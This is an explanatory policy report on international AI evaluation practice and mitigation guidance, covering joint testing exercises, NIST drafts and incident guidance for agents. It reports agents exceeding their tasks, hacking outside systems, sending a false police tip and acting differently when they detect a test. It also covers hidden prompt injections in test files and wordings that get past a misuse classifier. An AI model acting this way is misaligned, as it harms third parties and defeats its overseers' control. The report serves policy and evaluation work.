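Elicitation involves many smaller settings, and the agency should record each one it tries, including those it abandons. It should note how much reasoning the model was allowed, whether the safeguards were on, and how the agency combined several attempts at a question. The members ask evaluators to choose a method of combining attempts that fits what they want to measure, and to report it. They do not prescribe a number of attempts, so the two governments that reported 20% and 89% for the same invented model could both have followed the document.

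The agency should start with small trial runs and move to the full test set once everything works, debugging throughout. Evaluators should look for models that cheat, for instance by finding the answers online, and for signs that a model has detected the test and changed its behaviour. They should also look for refusals, which a marking program may record as wrong answers.

A less obvious problem is that the model may be running badly. The same open-weight model can have different capabilities depending on which company serves it, and an agency that hosts its own copy can misconfigure it. The members suggest comparing early results with the developer's published scores or other people's evaluations, and investigating any large difference. For a new model, though, the developer's scores may be the only ones available, so an independent tester may have to rely on the developer to check its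 own setup.

### A shared method built on an American draft

Much of this comes from NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. CAISI released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and the Network's members still cited the draft when their document came out in July.

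The draft has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's document follows the first two closely but has no counterpart to the third, apart from scattered advice on uncertainty and record-keeping. It takes its three principles for designing a protocol from the draft: comparability, resemblance to real conditions, and control of costs. It also refers readers to the draft for detail at almost every step. Some terms differ, and what the Network calls "capability elicitation" is "performance optimisation" in the American draft.

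An agency that adopts the Network's document therefore relies on a text that one member can still change. During the consultation, researchers at Princeton University told NIST that accuracy was not a sufficient objective and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate one. If NIST accepts this, its final text could go beyond what the Network's members have agreed to. That need not be a problem, but somebody will have to keep the two documents consistent.

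### What an agency still lacks

The members were open about the limits of their document. Besides tests of safeguards, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results, it leaves out:

- evaluations of agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps;
- tests that need experts to judge whether a model works at a professional level;
- *propensity evaluations*, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as distinct from whether it can;
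- open-world evaluations, an emerging approach;
- building new evaluations.

For some of these they refer readers to other organisations, such as METR on agents and RAND on uplift studies.

If the agency follows every step, it might find that the model answers 80% of the final questions correctly. It would then know the model's score on a particular kind of question, with a margin of error, and another agency could repeat the test. It wouldn't know whether a criminal with the model would do better than a criminal with a search engine, whether the version on sale would refuse to answer, or whether the model could carry out an attack by itself. The document also gives no guidance on whether 80% is high enough to require stronger safeguards.

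Excluding new evaluations matters most to countries whose problems existing benchmarks do not cover. An agency worried about a local form of fraud will probably have to write its own tasks, as Kenya's institute did in one of the joint exercises.

### Three rounds of joint tests

By then, the members had tested models together three times. Each time, they said they were studying methods, not judging whether any model was safe.

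| Exercise | Models | What they tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, knowledge in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 (languages) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B; Mistral Large only for hacking | Responses to harmful and harmless requests in ten languages; hacking tasks | Singapore, Japan, Australia; United Kingdom for hacking |
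| July 2025 (agents) | Unnamed: two as agents, two as judges, two for hacking | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages; hacking tasks | Singapore, France, South Korea; United Kingdom, Australia and the EU AI Office for hacking |

The pilot shows most clearly how competent testers can get different results, because three institutes tested the same model on the same questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports two gaps between their results, with quite different causes.

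One gap between the institutes' results was accidental. All three gave the model eight worked examples before each school mathematics problem and had it reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States used the same examples. But Singapore measured an accuracy of 89.9%, the United Kingdom 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The institutes shared their code, read one another's transcripts, and traced the differences to how their programs extracted answers from the model's text and how long they let it write. A model can solve a problem and still score nothing if the program cuts it off before it states the answer. After correction, Singapore's accuracy was 96.2%.

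The other gap came from deliberate differences in method. The institutes gave the model a reading test that includes questions with no answer, and used a measure that combines how much of its answer is right with how much of the right answer it gives. The model scored 73.3 in the United Kingdom's tests, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the United States'. The American testers had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions. The British and Singaporean testers used basic instructions without step-by-step reasoning, though Singapore added four worked examples. The institutes concluded that reporting results for a range of approaches describes a model better than any single score.

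Sharing code and logs would resolve a disagreement like the one over mathematics within days or weeks. It would explain the disagreement over reading but not resolve it, because the agencies would still have to decide how much effort suits their purpose. Both tests were also very easy for a model of that size, and neither tested for dangerous capabilities.

### What changes with the language

The second exercise was closer to regulators' concerns. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated 699 English prompts into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to trick a model out of its instructions. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages. A third model judged the answers,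 and people from the institutes then marked the same answers in the languages they knew.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with results within about 10–15% of the English ones. They held up best against requests to violate intellectual property and worst against attempts to trick the model. Mandarin Chinese and Japanese also lagged, so the problem was not limited to languages with little training data.

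The more useful findings concern how to mark the models' answers. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they tended to avoid a flat refusal, which speakers might find impolite. A marking system developed on English answers could mistake the warning for a refusal in the first group and miss the polite refusal in the second.

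*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) collects the disagreement rates from the exercise. The automated judge differed from the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The highest rates were 18.9% for Japanese and 15.0% for Telugu. The human marks are also imperfect, because most languages had few reviewers and some reviewers marked the same answer differently when they saw it again.

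For the hacking tests, the British institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges, and on about 13,000 prompts from a non-public French benchmark, making ten attempts at each. This time the members agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which they found saved much of the work of reconciling results afterwards. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes released at the Paris AI summit, contains no scores for these tests, so an outside agency can learn only from the procedure.

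### Testing agents

The third exercise was the largest, and it tested agents. They are harder to test than chatbots because the evaluator has to judge a series of actions as well as a final answer. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes gave each agent 156 tasks per language and simulated tools, such as email or banking functions. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group was innocent but easy to mishandle, such as a request to post a list of messages when one of them contained a password.

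Human markers passed the larger, closed model on 33–57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller open-weight model on 14–35%. The best results for any category in the earlier exercise were around 99%. This suggests that safeguards built for conversation carry over poorly to agents, but the pass rates also count failures on innocent tasks. An agent failed an innocent task if it refused to do it or could not work the tools, and in English about 30% of innocent tasks failed because the agent could not complete them. A low pass rate can therefore mean that an agent is dangerous or that it is bad at carrying out tasks. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting each type of task separately, which a regulator would need to distinguish the two.

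Some failures came from the tests themselves. When translators changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could not find the person. Occasionally an agent noticed that the situation was simulated. One such agent agreed to create a false identity and apply for a social security number with it, and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. It's hard to know whether it would have refused outside a test.

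The automated judges did worse than before. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human markers on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%, with the highest rates mostly in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both rated as harmless a request for the agent to move money out of stolen accounts. The judges were usually more lenient than people, though not in Mandarin. The weaker judge disagreed with people on an average of 28% of tasks. If every such disagreement were on the lenient side, an agent with a true pass rate of 35% would appear to pass 63%, and an agency that could not afford human markers might clear it. UK AISI's summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, concludes that such judges cannot yet reliably replace people for this work.

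France's institute found a partial remedy in rewording the judge's instructions. The original instructions had the judge identify the type of task before marking it, although the testers already knew the type. The French version dropped that question and added one about whether the tools had worked, which would help to separate dangerous agents from clumsy ones. The institute tried this version once, on a different model, as a proof of concept.

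In the hacking part, three institutes varied one setting at a time on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. Changing the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. Raising the limit on how much text a model could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) hardly helped either. One model had reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but it kept repeating itself without making progress. UK AISI cautions that stronger models may behave differently, in which case too low a limit could hide what they can do.

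The number of attempts mattered more. On 49% of the Intercode tasks, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. The other model did so on 57%. So for about half of the tasks, whether a model can do them depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises also count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, as the second government did in the invented hacking case.

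The models ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, which may also have lowered their scores. Those tasks could still be solved in other ways, which a better model would probably have found.

The published accounts of the exercise differ on how two models responded to changes in temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more or less random. In the full report, Model E gets worse as the temperature rises and Model F is hardly affected, which Seah and colleagues attribute to other settings that kept Model F's output from becoming too varied. The British summary reverses these results. The summary probably has the labels swapped, because the full report contains the supporting analysis. The institutes withheld the models' names, so the error misleads nobody about a particular product, but outside agencies also cannot check the finding or use it when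 they test the same models.

### Who took part

The United States led the pilot with Britain and Singapore, but the published lists of participants for the two later exercises leave it out. For the exercise on languages, this is slightly misleading, because the United States played a small part. Vij and colleagues do not list it, and neither does *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. But the Paris summary and the version on the Singapore institute's website, both by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, name it among the members that contributed input and analysis to the hacking tests. Adan and colleagues, who coded every member's role in each exercise, found no sign that the Americans ran a model this time, and none of the credited authors came from their institute.

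The United States seems to have stayed out of the agent exercise. UK AISI and Seah and colleagues name the same nine participants, without the United States. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not list it either, and Adan and colleagues record it as absent. A notice from Japan AISI mentions ten participating countries, but this is probably a loose reference to the Network's ten members. None of these accounts gives a reason for the absence. The testers did use American code, which CAISI had written and made public, to run their copy of Cybench.

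The institutes also played very unequal roles in the joint exercises. Singapore and Britain led parts of all three and ran models in each. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, along with the tools needed for those tasks, but Singapore ran the tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain the pattern. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role, and they may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

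Translating questions and marking answers does not show that a country can repeat a test. This matters for harmonisation because one agency's ability to check another's findings would depend largely on being able to repeat its tests. One institute also produced nearly all the main results in the language and fraud tests, so testers had little opportunity to diverge as they had in the pilot, which limits what the exercises can reveal.

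Adan and colleagues found no further exercise by the whole Network up to October 2026, but the institutes of Singapore and South Korea have continued on a smaller scale. Their paper *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) covers agents that handled sensitive information during 12 routine office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. They chose the subject because the 2025 exercise had shown that agents could mishandle such information even without an attacker. Two institutes can organise joint work more easily than ten, and the smaller partner may get to do more of it.

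### The questions still open

After San Diego, the members listed five questions they had not agreed on. By July 2026, three institutes had each published a paper answering one of them, UK AISI reported from a Network meeting in Seoul. Each paper gives one institute's view and is not joint guidance. Canada's paper covers what evaluators should disclose.

Singapore's institute considered how to test a whole AI system, meaning the model plus the tools, data and filters around it in a product. It recommends identifying the risks of that system, building a realistic test environment and using data that represent its actual users. It also recommends measuring how the system reached a result as well as the result itself, and scoring with a combination of fixed rules, automated judges and people. This fits what the institutes had learned from testing agents, when unrealistic tools and unreliable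 judges had both caused problems. The drawback is that the findings apply only to the system tested. A model that is safe in a bank's help desk, where it can only look up opening hours, may not be safe in a program that can send payments, so an agency would have to test both.

When time, money and expertise are short, France's national institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, advises evaluators to first identify the decision a test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. If a ministry intends to require monitoring whatever the score, for example, testing whether monitoring is needed would waste effort. INESIA then recommends quick, light tests, followed by deeper ones if the results justify them, with the limitations clearly stated.

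This is probably the most practical advice for a small agency, but it works only if light tests can detect a problem, and a test with little elicitation may miss it. The Network's own document, completed the same month, leaves open which steps an evaluator with few resources should take first.

The members have not yet agreed on report templates or on risk models, their term for theories of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. The July document partly addresses risk models by allowing evaluators to use threat models when they argue that an indirect benchmark is relevant. An evaluator who only wants to rank AI models by score may not need a risk model, but an agency deciding on safeguards does. Even if both follow the Network's guidance in full, the evaluator's report may lack the information the agency needs.

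The members' next joint guidance is to concentrate on agents.

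## What does the published mitigation guidance tell developers and agencies to do?

The Network's members agree on how to measure some of what a model can do, but an agency that finds a dangerous ability must look elsewhere for advice on reducing the risk. Much of that advice is about people who try to use a model to cause harm. Cybersecurity agencies have written guidance on protecting AI systems from theft and tampering. In October 2026, British and American bodies added guidance on agents that go beyond their task without being told to. All of this guidance is voluntary, so its effect depends partly on whether outsiders can tell if a developer has followed it.

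### The American draft on misuse

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) is the most detailed American text on misuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote it mainly for the companies that develop large general-purpose models, since they know most about how a model works and decide how to release it. It also has shorter advice for cloud companies, websites that host models, app stores, outside testers and government agencies. The second draft, from January 2025, sets out seven objectives, each with suggested practices and examples of documents that would show what the developer had done. Several of the practices involve a *red team*, a group that plays the attacker.

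| Objective | What the developer does | What an outsider could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | Forecasts the model's abilities from similar models already in use, writes threat profiles, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is | The profiles, the reasons for thinking they cover enough, and earlier forecasts set against what happened |
| Plan | Decides which safeguards each expected ability would need | The criteria for that choice, and the steps to take if the safeguards prove too weak |
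| Protect the model | Guards against theft by outsiders and staff, where theft would add to the risk | Results of security tests |
| Measure | Tests the model's abilities and has a red team attack the safeguards | Methods in enough detail to repeat; the red team's skills, time and access |
| Mitigate | Adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and changes or delays the release if the risk is still too high | Evidence that the safeguards work, and the grounds for the decision to release |
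| Monitor and respond | Watches for misuse, handles incidents, and protects people who report flaws | How the developer monitors each channel through which people get the model; its policy on outside researchers |
| Disclose | Publishes regular reports and shares verified cases of misuse | The reports, and a list of who received further details |

A threat profile is much like a threat model but also sets out the chain of tasks that leads to harm. Developers should write these profiles before they train the model, so they have to begin with evidence from similar models already in use. One ability may need several profiles because, for example, a criminal gang and a foreign state would both want a tool that finds software flaws but would use it differently.

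The strictest advice concerns theft. A developer that relies on confidentiality to prevent misuse should develop the model only once it has made theft sufficiently unlikely, and should adjust or halt the work if that changes. The advice on release is less strict. A developer whose safeguards leave too much risk should decide whether to change or delay the release. It should also consider a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning how to misuse a model after it comes out.

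An agency could use the suggested documents as a checklist, but a complete file would show only that the developer had gone through the steps. The institute lets each developer set its own risk tolerance, so two developers could submit equally thorough files and release models that pose very different risks. The agency would still need its own threshold for acceptable risk.

The second draft followed comments from more than 70 experts on the first, which came out in July 2024. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute added appendices on measurement, cyber misuse, and chemical and biological misuse. It adapted the advice for developers of open models and recommended more steps for other companies in the supply chain. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk.

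Five days after the draft appeared, President Trump revoked the executive order that supplied its definition of a dual-use foundation model, which removed part of the draft's legal basis. The comment period closed on 15 March 2025, and it is unclear whether NIST has issued a final version since. An agency that relies on the text should therefore cite it as a draft, not as settled American policy.

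### Testing one safeguard

The safeguards listed in the draft range from filtering dangerous material out of the training data to releasing a model in stages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) groups a similar set by whether they limit what the model can do, shape its behaviour, detect and stop misuse, or restrict who gets access. A developer can't tell from either list whether a particular safeguard is good enough.

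UK AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they are sufficient, and plan how to check them after release. Developers should then argue that the evidence and the plan together are enough.

The gang that wants to hold a hospital to ransom has modest skills. It needs to find a flaw in the hospital's software, write a program to exploit it, get into the network and lock the files. The model could help mainly with the first two tasks. The developer has a *classifier*, a second program that flags and blocks suspicious requests, and it closes an account at the third flag. The developer decides that the safeguard must stop the gang from getting enough help for an attack before the gang loses its account.

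Suppose an attack takes 20 useful answers and the classifier catches 95% of plainly worded requests. With plain wording, the gang has almost no chance of getting all 20 before the third flag. But if it finds a wording that gets past the classifier nine times in ten, and each request is independent of the others, it will get all 20 before the third flag about 62% of the time. The developer can still truthfully report that the classifier catches 95% of requests on its list, but it needs to know how hard it would be for the gang to find such a wording.

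The draft advises comparing a red team's skills, time and money with the attacker's, and making the team's job easier if it has fewer of these resources. If the team works on a harmless substitute for the real task, the substitute should be at least as easy. A team that fails at an easier task probably could not do the real one either, but failure at a harder task would show little about whether it could.

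If four specialists search for two weeks and find no reusable wording that gets past the classifier, that is reasonable evidence that it would stop a gang that would give up sooner. The evidence is weaker if the gang can buy a wording someone else has found, and very weak if the gang can open a new account whenever it loses one. The developer might therefore add identity checks, watch for published ways around the classifier, and repeat the test after release.

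Stricter safeguards also burden honest users. If the classifier wrongly flags one legitimate request in 1,000, a hospital's own security engineer who sends 1,000 requests has about an 8% chance of being wrongly flagged three or more times. Human review before the developer closes an account would prevent many of these mistakes, but it takes time and lets staff read private exchanges. As a compromise, the draft suggests using automated scanning to select cases for people to check.

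Other safeguards need different evidence. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering training data was an effective and selective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it. Testing only the released model would not reveal that weakness.

### What the commenters wanted

Some critics worried that NIST's first draft was not consistent enough with other guidance. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, pointed out that NIST mostly wrote of "capabilities of concern". The usual term in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) and in several companies' frameworks was "dangerous capabilities". They also wanted the draft to fit the G7's code of conduct and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies had made at Seoul, so that developers would not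 have to duplicate work.

The institute partly accommodated them. It removed "capabilities of concern" from the main text of the second draft, and developers may align their public reports with both sets of promises. But the institute did not use a single replacement term throughout, so an agency comparing British and American documents still has to check whether different terms have different meanings.

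Schuett and colleagues were also unsure which models the draft covered. They estimated that at least 180 published models already met the American definition's conditions on size and type of training. The remaining condition, high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or health, was much harder to apply. They suggested naming clear cases, such as any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and extending at least part of the advice to specialised biological design tools. The second draft keeps the old definition and does not cover smaller, specialised models, though a footnote acknowledges that they can also cause harm.

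Their other main criticism was about how developers should decide whether to release a model. They recommended thresholds based on what a model can do, each tied to adequate safeguards, rather than simply comparing an estimated probability and severity of harm with a fixed limit. This seems more practical, because risk estimates can vary so much with a guess about the number of attackers. For the most capable models, they also proposed a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the second draft, the institute asks developers to justify their safeguards with evidence, which is a large part of a safety case, but it does not require the whole argument in one place.

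By September 2026, OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Schuett and colleagues had asked for safety cases only before release. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

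Two American groups commented on the second draft. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) considered it a marked improvement but wanted developers to consult independent experts at every important stage, because employees have an interest in the outcome. It wanted some of these experts to be social scientists, who may know more than engineers about how criminals behave. CDT also asked the institute to explain the purpose of each document it recommended. This would help agencies too, because a record a company keeps for itself may be of little use to a regulator.

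CDT's third concern was privacy. The draft already told developers to protect users' privacy while monitoring for misuse, but CDT wanted it to recommend methods that show the developer only anonymous, aggregate data. Such methods can reveal that a type of misuse is spreading, but they would not identify the gang in the example. A developer that wants to close particular accounts will therefore need a way to examine a few of them more closely.

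The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2025) recommended a new practice in which developers check which cases of misuse their systems missed and why, then fix the gaps. It also proposed dividing a model's life more finely, into seven stages, so that each safeguard would have a clear place. Its most far-sighted suggestion was to treat the model itself as a possible insider threat. IST thought that capable agents with legitimate access might depart from their intended task, or even work together to get around controls, and it called research on this underdeveloped. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

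### Why the cybersecurity agencies agreed sooner

National cybersecurity agencies published their first joint advice on AI in November 2023, more than two and a half years before the Network's first joint guidance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the work on *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and agencies from 18 countries endorsed it. The document is for organisations that build AI systems and has sections on design, development, deployment and operation. Under the guidelines, developers should study likely attacks during design, check the software and data they get from suppliers, protect the model's files, and prepare for incidents before they release anything.

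Later papers cover narrower subjects. *AI Data Security*, published by American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies in May 2025, covers the data used to train and run AI systems. Someone may tamper with data before a developer buys it, or the data may gradually stop matching the conditions in which the system works. The agencies recommend recording where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes. In *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and its partners focus on how an AI system connects to other systems, and advise organisations to match the AI system's autonomy to the risk. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), covers the design and use of agents.

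Usually one agency writes most of the joint guidance and invites others to comment, and those that are satisfied co-sign it and publish or promote it at home. No country has to change its law, and an agency that dislikes the text can stay out without blocking it. By signing, an agency endorses the advice but does not commit to inspecting anyone or accepting another country's inspection.

The intelligence services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared secret information for decades, and their cybersecurity agencies were already issuing joint warnings about ordinary software. The AI institutes had to build comparable relationships almost from nothing.

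Security specialists also had a common vocabulary. When American agencies published their advice on agents in October 2026, they marked it "TLP:CLEAR", which means that anyone may share it. The label comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams in many countries use to show who may receive a document. The agencies also linked their advice to entries in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used catalogue of security measures. An agency abroad that already uses the catalogue can find the matching measure even if it dislikes the American term "super intelligence".

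Their aims were probably also easier to agree on. Almost no government wants criminals to steal a model or corrupt a hospital's data, but governments can disagree much more about whether a model should answer a biologist's question about a dangerous virus, because refusing may prevent an attack or delay a vaccine.

Their agreement covers a smaller part of the problem, however. A developer could protect its model perfectly from thieves and still sell the gang access to it. A general recommendation to protect a model's files also doesn't specify whether the protection should stop an amateur or a foreign intelligence service. This guidance suits agencies with few staff because they can check much of it directly. An inspector can see whether a password still works after its expiry date or whether a file's signature matches. The agency would have to organise something like the red-team exercise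 to find out whether a model would help a determined gang.

### When the agent exceeds its task

Guidance on misuse assumes that a person is causing the harm, and most security guidance assumes an outside attacker or a disloyal employee. But in 2026, several agents under test acted against outside systems or people without being told to. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, concluded that models had outpaced several of the practices used to manage them, and that risks were now appearing during development. The institute described the technical practices it considered most urgent and offered to develop them with companies and other governments. It did not seek to impose requirements, but thought the results could later inform formal standards.

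Four days later, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA, the American signals intelligence agency) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST's author was CAISI, which appears in the document under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but companies that deploy such agents may also apply it. According to ExecutiveGov, members of a group on agents in NIST's AI consortium commented on the text.

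The document introduces the term *SI (super intelligence) control incident*. Such an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions without instruction and so breach the operator's explicit or implied limits on the task, or its means of human oversight. A near miss stops short of this but makes it imminent or reasonably foreseeable. Frances Green, a lawyer, explains in the National Law Review that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its data is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, for example when an agent hacks another company. But a control incident need not involve hacking. An agent could make an unauthorised payment, write to someone outside the company or move machinery.

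The word "uninstructed" excludes cases where an agent follows an attacker's instructions. If an agent obeys a hidden command on a web page to steal passwords, the agencies do not treat the theft as primarily a control incident. The theft is a control incident if the agent steals the passwords because they would help it finish its work. This distinction helps the developer, which needs better protection against hidden commands in the first case and better training or containment in the second. But the owner of the passwords suffers the same loss in both cases, so an agency that counts only control incidents will miss part of the harm that agents do.

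Two developers could also classify the same event differently, because the definition depends on what counts as a "significant" action and an "implicit" limit. If an agent looks up an answer online during a test, one company may record a control incident, while another may decide that its rules never excluded internet searches. Defining each agent's permitted scope beforehand, as recommended, should reduce such disagreements.

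The ten practices follow an incident through five stages:

- **Prepare.** Put technical controls in place (practice 1) and get staff ready to respond (2). An agent should have as little access as its task allows and reach the network only through a monitored route. Operators should expect it to find mistakes in their set-up.
- **Detect.** Monitor for unexpected activity (3), and test and protect the monitors (4). Operators should watch the agent's reasoning and actions as well as its computers and network traffic, and keep the records where it cannot alter them.
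- **Respond.** Preserve and analyse evidence (5), and stop the activity (6). This includes checking whether similar agents took part. People should verify the main facts, and any AI that helps them should come from a different family of models.
- **Recover.** Confirm that containment works before restarting (7), for example by replaying the agent's actions to see whether the new controls would have caught them.
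- **Report.** Work with the people and organisations affected (8), notify the government (9) and share information publicly (10).

Recovering from an incident during training raises a problem that ordinary security teams do not have. If a developer penalises the agent for what the monitors saw, the agent could learn to hide the action instead of avoiding it. The agencies therefore recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect next time.

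An inspector could check several of these practices by asking the operator to shut an agent down, show that a decoy file raises an alarm when the agent opens it, or replay a past incident. It would be harder to judge whether management was right to start a training run. The agencies recommend assessing the risk beforehand and starting only once leaders are satisfied with it, but a leader under commercial pressure may be satisfied too easily. The agencies do advise using independent external auditors.

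OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes company practices that are similar in many respects. OpenAI says it trains models without live internet access, monitors all internal uses that involve tools, and regularly has its strongest models try to escape from their test environments. It also says it learned from the Hugging Face incident not to rely on isolation alone. A foreign agency would need access to OpenAI's records or systems to check these claims.

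The co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticised the American practices in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (TechRadar). By his count, four developers disclosed about 30 reports of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and he estimated that about half had reached an outside party. None of the victims he named was training or testing such an agent when it was affected, so none belonged to the document's main audience. He also objected that, under the practices, operators monitor the model, its software, the computers and the network, but not the accounts and digital keys an agent uses to act in somebody else's system.

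His company could benefit from more demand for such monitoring, but the gap is real. The American agencies tell developers to notify affected parties, including those who were not the agent's final target, and to share a timeline with them. This helps a victim only after the developer notices the incident. In one case he cites, an agent sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia and the developer did not notice for 72 days. An organisation that might become a victim therefore needs its own records and advice.

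NIST's plans may fill part of the gap. More than 400 people attended a workshop in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on it in November. NIST also intends to update SP 800-61, its main guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. One set of guidance would then cover both the hidden command and the agent's own decision, even if under different headings.

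NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish the continuing exchange of safety knowledge from formal notice to a government body about a particular incident. A company may share lessons more willingly if doing so doesn't mean admitting it broke the law. But an agency needs reports of particular incidents to count them or warn other victims. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent cases only through independent research and voluntary disclosures.

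### Where the advice conflicts

An agency could easily combine most of this guidance, since all of it recommends studying the threat first, limiting access, monitoring, and preparing for failure. The most serious conflict arises in realistic tests, where evaluators should give a model good tools and perhaps remove its safeguards to find out what an attacker could do, but should also give an agent as little as possible to keep it contained.

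UK AISI has faced this conflict in its own work. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents acted against real targets. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and redesigned the evaluations, with support from the NCSC, before it resumed most of the work. Restricting internet access makes a test safer, but it can hide abilities that depend on the open internet. Evaluators can imitate the internet inside a closed system, though an agent may notice the imitation and behave differently.

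Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, covers the same kind of test and shows that the security and agent guidance are beginning to merge. It applies to agents with access to tools, passwords or networks, and to models whose safeguards testers have reduced. It advises operators to use passwords that expire quickly, rehearse an emergency shutdown, and not rely only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. The advice does not cover agents in everyday use.

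The misuse draft encourages developers to let vetted outside researchers work with less restricted models and to promise not to sue those who act in good faith, but a security team would normally prefer fewer people to have such access. Long, detailed logs help investigators but may contain private information, and Green advises companies to reconcile investigators' needs with privacy before an incident occurs.

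| Issue | Misuse guidance | Security guidance | Guidance on agents | Do they fit together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | A person who uses the model | An attacker on the AI system | An agent that acts without instruction | Yes, if an agency covers all three; one incident may belong under several |
| First step | Threat profiles before training | Study of likely attacks on the system and its suppliers | Risk assessment before a run or group of runs | Yes; one assessment could serve all three |
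| Access | Less restricted versions for vetted researchers | As few people and programs as possible | As little as the agent's task allows | Outside testers need carefully controlled exceptions |
| Test conditions | Close to those of a real attacker | Separate from live systems | Strict limits on networks and tools | They conflict when a realistic test needs the internet |
| Monitoring | Users' requests, with privacy protected | Systems, data and accounts | Reasoning, actions, computers and networks | Mostly, but long records can threaten privacy |
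| Disclosure | Methods and results, without details that would help attackers | Security flaws, often after a repair is ready | Affected parties, government, then the public where appropriate | Partly; the timing and the audience differ |
| Evidence | Red-team results and an argument that they suffice | Technical checks and records | Shutdown tests and replays of past incidents | Yes, but passing one kind of check does not replace another |

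## What do the chemical and biological weapons bodies add?

Most of the guidance so far comes from specialists in AI and computer security. Writing a threat profile for a chemical attack also requires knowing at which stages attempts to make a weapon fail, and the AI institutes are too new to have much experience of that. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has inspected stockpiles, factories and the sites of alleged attacks since 1997. In 2025 it carried out 200 inspections at chemical plants in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

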